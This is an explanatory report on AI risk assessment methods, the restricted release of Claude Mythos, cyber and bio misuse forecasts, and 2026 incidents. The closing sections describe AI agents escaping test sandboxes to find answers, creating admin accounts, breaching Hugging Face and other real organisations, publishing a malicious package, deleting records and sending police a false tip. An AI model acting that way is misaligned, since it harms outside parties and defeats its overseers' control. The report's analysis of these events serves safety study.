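The same approach can show how a company might lose control of its own AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's software. The paper reconstructs the company from public documents and combines STPA with two related methods. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious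 harm.

One of these methods, which examines plans for gaps, showed that the public documents did not name who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, pausing a system or keeping access rules up to date. They named someone who could expand a system's deployment but nobody who could restrict it. Real companies may have assigned these duties internally, but outsiders cannot check.

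STPA showed that a correct decision can come too late. Staff may recognise that they need to stop an agent but lose time because the warning reached them late or they have to wait for approval.

The third method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up. Over months, staff may grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught a real problem, and review more code without extra reviewers. Each change may be reasonable, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. The result is a slow common-cause failure. A new model can reduce the margin overnight if the safeguards still suit the previous model.

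Barrett and colleagues describe other organisational causes. Regulators may set no clear limits, or a company may depend too heavily on a system to switch it off. Managers may also relax the rules after a quiet period because they mistake good luck for safety. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of every significant change, which can reveal weak safeguards before an accident does.

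Neither study shows how often any of this happens. Barrett and colleagues tried their framework on a hypothetical system, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm their findings. They suggest that companies track the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. An auditor could use these figures to tell whether safeguards are weakening.

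### Wargames as a source of scenarios

Analysts can also get scenarios from an opponent. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University about a swarm of AI-controlled drones guarding a military base. The defending team used a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version.

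The attackers proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the defenders' system, 11 were ones the defenders had not anticipated, and 10 succeeded at least in part. One attack failed because the defenders already had a suitable protection, and another succeeded because they had none.

If the attackers' ideas were a fair sample of what could go wrong, the defenders' list covered slightly less than half of the possibilities (10 of 21). The true share may be lower, because both teams were likely to think of the most obvious attacks. The success rate is less certain than the number of new ideas, because Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical testing could determine the outcome of one attack.

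A hospital could run a similar exercise without imagining an attacker. One group could play an overworked night shift and look for situations where the assistant's orders go wrong. The safety team could then check how many of those situations its STPA had already covered.

### Do separate teams find the same hazards?

In the drone exercise, the two teams named the same four losses, although the defenders put death and injury first and the attackers put sensitive information first. They also found most of the same hazards, but the defenders missed that a drone could become uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues say the teams' findings overlap because hazards do not depend on how engineers build the system.

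The later steps leave more room for disagreement. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that different analysts may draw different control structures, which strongly affects the rest of the analysis. In the hospital, a team that left the pharmacy out of its diagram would probably miss the extended prescription.

Formal tests of STPA give mixed results. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compared STPA with two similar methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. Reliability here meant whether the same analysts got the same results when they repeated the work, and agreement between different teams could be worse.

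In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But each method had only one analyst, so the result may partly reflect who used STPA.

Combining several people's analyses seems to help. Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that a related method had high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses. If three analysts each find 60 percent of the hazards independently, together they find 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Colleagues with the same training will find fewer because they tend to overlook the same hazards, which is a reason to include nurses and laboratory staff as well as engineers.

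Wisakanto and colleagues leave tests of hazard coverage and consistency with their spreadsheet to future studies. They concede that different assessors may not reach exactly the same risk levels.

### Breadth, cost and numbers

| | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covers many uses of a model, each in less depth | Covers one setting in depth, including accidents in which no part fails |
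| Cost | High for thorough versions, lower for quick ones | Often high, and rises with the detail of the control structure |
| Repeatability | Not yet tested | Weak to moderate in one test |
| Result | A risk level from 0 to 9 for each scenario | Unsafe actions, scenarios and safety requirements, with no number |

Neither method guarantees a complete list, and proponents of both acknowledge this. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews comparisons of STPA with older methods. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards, but several other studies recommended combining it with methods such as FMEA.

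More thorough analysis takes more time and effort. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents an extended version of STPA that also covers how developers build and train a model. This version revealed hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but was more complex and took longer. Wisakanto and colleagues offer 11 versions of their assessment, from a quick review of broad groups to a detailed study of interactions, and warn that the deeper ones may require too many resources for smaller organisations or urgent decisions.

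A radiotherapy study, *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, shows how this can work in a hospital. An outside team did most of the STPA, which reduced the work for clinical staff but may have led the team to miss some scenarios. Because STPA does not rank risks, the analysts set priorities based on the department's interests, such as its recent experiences and possible gaps in its protections. A hospital with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget has to rank them, and a rough score with written reasons may be better than a preference that nobody can check.

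### Khlaaf's criticism and the case for estimating anyway

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objects to much of this borrowing from other industries. Khlaaf argues that methods such as FMEA and fault trees suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause and continue until someone changes the design. Replacing a hospital's worn-out pump will probably solve the problem, but reinstalling a faulty assistant brings the fault back. In machine learning, the designers also decide only how the model learns, not what it learns.

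This is a strong argument against calculating a model's safety from the failure rates of its parts. It does not rule out every failure rate, because the inputs that trigger a systematic fault may arrive at random. If the assistant always fails when a patient has two record numbers, and one patient in a thousand does, the failure rate is one in a thousand at this hospital. It could be one in fifty at a hospital that has just merged with another.

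The example supports Khlaaf's other main point, that assessors need defined operating conditions. Developers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly, such as highways in clear weather. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" vehicle. General-purpose models have no such limits, and Khlaaf argues that their many applications make an overall risk assessment "intractable".

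Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Assessors would specify the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the harm could arise, the assets at stake, and characteristics such as race or disability that could expose some people to more harm. In one example, a skin cancer classifier is trained on too few images of some groups and may miss cancers on darker skin. Khlaaf rates the severity "critical" and the frequency "probable", but calls estimating such probabilities for AI an open problem.

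Wisakanto and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than a precise answer to a narrower one. Companies are already releasing general-purpose models, and waiting for failure data could mean ignoring serious risks until they cause harm. A rough estimate can still be useful when the stakes are high. If the chance of an event that would kill 10 million people is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is between 10 and 1,000. Even the lower end of that very wide range could justify an inexpensive precaution.

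Carlucci and colleagues disagree about loss of control. There has never been a catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate, and they think estimates from public information would give a false impression of precision. They are more open to estimates of misuse risk in cybersecurity, where analysts have decades of data on attacks. They also expect that a company with its own incident records could rank the hazards they found.

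The disagreement is partly about who has to decide. A hospital can choose its setting and enforce it in software, for example by letting the assistant order only approved tests on wards that the safety team has studied. It should follow Khlaaf's advice, and STPA is a good way to do so because analysts cannot draw a control structure without specifying the setting. A developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of people cannot study every use in advance. It needs some estimate of the worst outcomes and can restrict access to the model while that estimate remains poor.

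## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. The company wanted these organisations to fix their software before attackers had an equally capable model. It based the decision on a forecast of misuse, which events in the eight months since have partly tested.

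### How analysts estimate misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying four terms:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

One of their examples is ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Suppose ten criminal groups, using little or no AI, each attack small and medium-sized businesses 200 times a year. If 6.4 percent of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim about $800,000, the groups carry out 128 successful attacks a year and cause about $102 million in damage.

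AI could raise every term, and different controls act on different terms:

| Term | Value without AI | How AI could raise it | A control that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 groups | Attacks take less skill | Restricting access to the model |
| Attempts per actor | 200 a year | Software does the slow work | Monitoring accounts for misuse |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | The model finds or exploits flaws that people would miss | Fixing flaws quickly |
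| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Attackers can take on richer targets | Keeping backups offline |

The four terms multiply, so if AI raised each by 50 percent, the damage would be about five times as high.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In the ransomware example, an attacker has to get through nine steps, each with a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, which gives the whole attack a 6.4 percent chance. If AI multiplied the chance at every step by 1.1, the overall chance would rise to about 15 percent. Defenders can likewise halve the expected damage by halving the attacker's chance at any one step.

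Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack and estimated that the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of them. No single factor explained most of the change across the nine, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent range for the ransomware scenario with AI is about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. Most of the figures came from language models playing the role of experts. Nine human experts who also estimated the ransomware scenario expected AI to increase the damage far more than the language models did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method also barely covers how defenders would respond, a serious gap when the main control is a head start for defenders. It is still useful for identifying which term a control is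 supposed to lower.

### What Anthropic expected, and who got access

Anthropic said it restricted the release because AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. If anyone could use such a model, people without expert skills could carry out expert attacks, which would raise the number of attackers and their chance of success. A flaw in a popular operating system or browser is also a common-cause failure, because the same attack works on every machine that runs the software.

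The restricted programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. In June it invited about 150 more organisations.

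IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement differential access, meaning that defenders get a capability before everyone else. The restriction keeps attackers from using the model and lets partners fix flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit with another model. Those fixes remain after the restriction ends, so it can do some good even if rivals soon catch up.

Early independent tests supported part of Anthropic's account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, significantly so in simulated multi-step attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That was the most important unknown in the forecast, because organisations with the most to lose usually have the best defences.

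### From Fable 5 to the November pause

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. An executive told Fortune (2026) that the company felt "more confident" in its safeguards. These included classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. According to The Hacker News (2026), the cybersecurity classifier blocks requests to plan an attack, evade defences or develop an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. Some blocked requests went to a weaker model.

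This replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on how they could use it. The new limit is harder to enforce because a classifier has to judge every request, and many requests for defence look just like requests for attack. For example, a bank may need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is real. An access list fails if an approved user leaks or abuses access, but it doesn't require judging each request.

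The US government intervened three days after the release. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that a government directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. The Irish Times's *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter as saying that US agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier.

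Anthropic objected that one narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The objection is reasonable because no safeguard on a public model is perfect. A jailbreak should be judged by how much harm it allows beyond what attackers can already do. Anthropic argued that this one added very little, since the method also worked on other models and security teams used it every day.

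The suspension was temporary, and by November a newer version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available. But the companies still withheld or delayed some models. In August, Anthropic reported that it was using a stronger model internally and had no plans to release it. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

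On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, with no set end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In a separate decision, the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

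The June and November decisions are consistent if the required standard rises with the model's capability. A classifier that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be good enough when each missed request does little damage, but inadequate when the next model could help with a far worse attack. But outsiders cannot check this reasoning unless Anthropic publishes its classifiers' failure rate and the highest rate it would accept.

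### Thresholds for severe harm

The leading companies have frameworks that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deaths in the thousands would be level 3 of 6 on Wisakanto and colleagues' severity scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, describes the weapons a model could help someone make. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", which a model reaches when it could add to expected harm on a severe scale.

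| Company | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical: the model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Adequate safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model |
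| Anthropic | The model could significantly help expert teams to make novel weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes | A published risk analysis; the strictest protections are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level for misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Stronger security, and a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before general release |

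A model that crosses a threshold needs different safeguards, but it can still be released to the public. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and the model is publicly available. The safety of such a release therefore depends on whether the safeguards are "adequate", a term the company itself has to interpret. Canada's benefit departments have a similar conflict of interest when they score their own systems.

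Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a judgement about cyberattacks, which its chemical and biological thresholds do not cover. The decision shows some willingness to act on a danger outside the formal thresholds, but a judgement of this kind is easier to reverse than a written rule.

OpenAI's definition could also miss much of the harm from cyber misuse unless assessors add up the damage from small crimes, as they should. The ransomware scenario costs $102 million a year, about a thousandth of $100 billion, and no single attack in it comes close to severe harm. Yet Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime as a whole already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that made thousands of small crimes slightly easier could do as much damage as one that enabled a single disaster.

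### How the cyber forecast has held up

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, because an attacker needs both.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If progress had followed the trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level in about November. This gap is a rough guide to how long a head start the restriction could offer.

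The improvement at finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on its code. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

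Newer models have since beaten a much harder test. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

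This largely answers the doubt raised in April about well-defended systems, but the conditions favoured the models. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A success rate near 100 percent under these conditions cannot replace the 6.4 percent in the ransomware formula.

In the ransomware example, the average attempt brings in about $10,600 in ransom (6.4 percent of $165,000). At $168 an attempt, the price of running the model would do little to limit the number of attempts, even if most of them failed. Safeguards, patches and active defenders would have to limit attacks instead.

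The most informative real case involved PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. After audits with OpenAI and Google models, researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over the computer running a site. PHP's developers planned to publish a fix on 21 October, but word leaked several hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how sites including the Internet Archive went offline while their operators installed the fix or waited for it. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation also temporarily restricted access to their sites.

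One of the flaws was 14 years old. People had known about it since 2024 but had not thought it significant, so its severity rating changed without any change to the software. Mowshowitz also quotes a security executive whose team had heard only that a PHP problem was coming and used a frontier model to find it that same night. If a defender could do this so quickly, an attacker could too, and Amazon reportedly saw attacks as early as 17 October, four days before the fix.

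By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This looks like a very large near miss, though some break-ins may have gone undetected, because a careful intruder can stay hidden for months. The fixes probably prevented a lot of damage, but how much depends on what attackers would have done without them, which is unknown.

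Repairing flaws can also cause damage. Between 12 and 17 November, several large American systems failed, including Microsoft's email and the system that air traffic depends on, which grounded flights across the country. *AI: ‘Vulnageddon’ Arrives, and It’s Here to Stay a While* (Parekh, 2026) reports that every operator ruled out hacking and that most blamed a faulty upgrade or fix. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that the country was "not under systemic attack". Parekh connects the failures to the rush to repair flaws found by AI, which is plausible, although ordinary upgrades can also fail. If he is right, an analysis of Project Glasswing should count damage from hurried patches as well as from attacks.

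So far, the evidence supports Anthropic's forecast about capability better than its forecast about harm. Models have become very good at attacking software, and operators have to fix flaws much faster. The disaster that some people feared has not happened, which could mean that the forecast was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. Eight months is too short a period to tell which. Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026) relays a CBS News report on recent attacks against several US federal agencies, but AI did not necessarily make those attacks possible.

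### Biological misuse is rarer and worse

Criminals attack computers every day, so analysts can base initial estimates of the harm on data about ransoms and repair costs. Deliberate epidemics are so rare that analysts have to start from expert judgement. Damage from an epidemic is also much harder to undo, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture, while a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day.

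The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about this risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The event was an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000 people. Multiplying the median expert's probability by 100,000 deaths gives a minimum for the expected number of deaths:

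| Situation | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capability in question | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| The same AI, with safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 400 |

By this estimate, AI adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the two precautions together prevent at least 1,100 of them. The true averages could be far higher, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people could kill many more. If such epidemics killed 10 million people on average, a 1.5 percent chance of one each year would mean 150,000 expected deaths a year.

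Most of the experts had expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. Tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in 2025. This shows that experts can be wrong by several years about when a capability will arrive, which is a reason to prepare safeguards early. It does not prove that the risk is now 1.5 percent, because solving written problems is different from doing laboratory work.

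Checking these figures against real events would be very slow. If the chance of an epidemic is 1.5 percent a year, there is an 86 percent chance that none occurs in ten years. If it is 0.3 percent a year, that chance is 97 percent. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right. Analysts can check ransomware estimates sooner because many attacks occur each year.

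Experiments can provide some evidence sooner. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. Only 5.2 percent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

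This trial is better evidence than a written test because it includes the practical difficulties that stop most beginners. It counts against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn any novice into a capable biologist. But so few people finished, about four in one group and five in the other, that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

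The result also applies only to the models and users tested. Models have improved much since mid-2025, and a trained biologist may know better than a novice which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Hong and colleagues' trial should make us more sceptical of alarming scores on written tests, but it cannot rule out that a late-2026 model would make a difference. Developers therefore need to repeat it with new models and more experienced participants.

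Companies have to decide in the meantime. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower biological threshold, and in November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. Since a mistake could be irreversible, companies should add safeguards when they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities. These safeguards will also deny some legitimate researchers help they need.

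### Restriction or wide defensive access

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the April restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Time matters because publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. Anthropic found that a Mythos-class model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, or even minutes, instead of weeks. A hospital that installs updates once a month was fairly safe when exploits took longer than that to appear, but it could now be exposed for most of the month.

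One argument for wider access is that a small software project, a town's waterworks or a hospital in a poor country may run the same vulnerable code as Microsoft without getting the same help from Project Glasswing. Attackers can also use other models, including ones that anyone can download and modify, so withholding one model reduces the number of capable attackers only until the others become as capable. Auditors found the PHP flaws using other companies' models, so restricting access too tightly would also make it harder for defenders to find such flaws.

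Another reason for openness is that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute partly answered this complaint by testing the model, but one government body is a poor substitute for thousands of independent researchers. A developer also gains publicity by calling its product too dangerous to release, so that claim needs more checking than usual.

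Wider access does not necessarily improve security. In its announcement expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Suppose a group of volunteers can fix 20 flaws a month, and wider access raises the number reported each month from 15 to 100. Their backlog would grow by 80 flaws a month, and an attacker with a similar model might find any of them. The volunteers would benefit more from help with writing and testing patches than from another tool for finding flaws.

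For software, it is sensible to give access first to the people who can fix the most widely used code, then to other defenders as fast as they can handle the flaws they find. Anthropic has moved in this direction by offering its search tools to trusted security teams on request, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. A public version with safeguards can follow once the most serious flaws are fixed. Restricting the model for much longer would help little, because defenders' head start shrinks as other models improve.

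The same schedule would be a mistake for biology. Defenders cannot patch the human body, and a method for making a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous after they learn of it. Vaccine researchers and public health laboratories have a good claim to the strongest models, but they are a small group, and a developer can check who they are and why they want access, then grant it without lifting the safeguards for everyone else.

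## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because people might misuse it. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems without being asked, mostly during tests by developers or a government institute. The most extensive breach was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

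In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet on 8 July, looking for answers to the test exercises. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them.

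In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes intrusions into systems and accounts with several different owners:

| Owner | What the agents reached or took |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 live servers, four private code repositories, and credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging |
| Hugging Face users | 14 account credentials that were already exposed online, rows from private datasets, and a 731 MB private file |
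| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Full control of the container running one application |
| A user of an unnamed storage service | One account, where the agents kept credentials and attack tools |
| OpenAI | Administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure |

The agents copied some of the private rows into a public dataset. At OpenAI itself, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with both access controls and monitoring, which would be a common-cause failure because one breach would compromise both safeguards.

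The agents also changed some of Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never went into use. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and Modal confirmed its platform was secure.

The agents got from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, twelve days after they had reached the internet. An alert about a later attack on OpenAI's own systems led to this discovery.

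OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected infrastructure. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the research model. Hugging Face had to do its own investigation and repairs. Counting only the stolen files would leave out this work by both companies.

### The decision of 27 June

OpenAI could have stopped the agents two weeks before the breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the same type of evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

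At the time of this decision, the agents were already out of bounds because they were moving through OpenAI's own network instead of a practice target. There was a case for the decision, since scanning a network is normal in a hacking test and a team that stopped at every such alert would never finish one. But anyone analysing the consequences would have had to ask what the agents could do next. The answers below come from OpenAI's later investigation.

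| Question | What was true on 27 June |
|---|---|
| What access do the agents have now? | They had gained administrator rights to the internal service the day before. |
| Has this happened before? | In May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message channel, and had also seen forbidden internet access. |
| Whose systems could they reach? | In May, agents in unrelated work had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. |
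| Will the existing controls stop them? | The agents already controlled part of the environment that was supposed to contain them. |
| Why are they doing this? | No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents facing these tasks looked for other ways to get the answers. |

The on-call staff probably did not have all these facts. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message channel or understand its importance. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it. Carlucci and colleagues identified the same danger in their imaginary AI company.

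The staff had reason to pause the test before they had every answer, because they could restart it later but could not undo a theft of data. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pause costs $200,000 and a breach of another company costs $20 million. The pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. Staff who could not rule out a risk of that size should have stopped the test and investigated.

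OpenAI had another chance to intervene on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the internal service. This time, responders found that the agents had taken over the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. They still faced tasks they could not solve and kept looking for a way around them. The company now concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

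### Anthropic's disclosures in July, September and October

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing partner, had left them connected.

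In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. In a sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

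The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is only limited reassurance.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). It argued that the models had reasonably believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defence and called the incidents "serious". It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and that, in a fourth incident in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems.

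The reassessment relied partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The results made a repeat look more likely, because correcting the model's information would not be enough to prevent one.

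Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, such as models that got around a fee or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The company described the real-world impact as "minimal". In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder.

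Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody would have had to anticipate that the model might submit a homicide tip.

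The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

### The UK test and the Medicare portal

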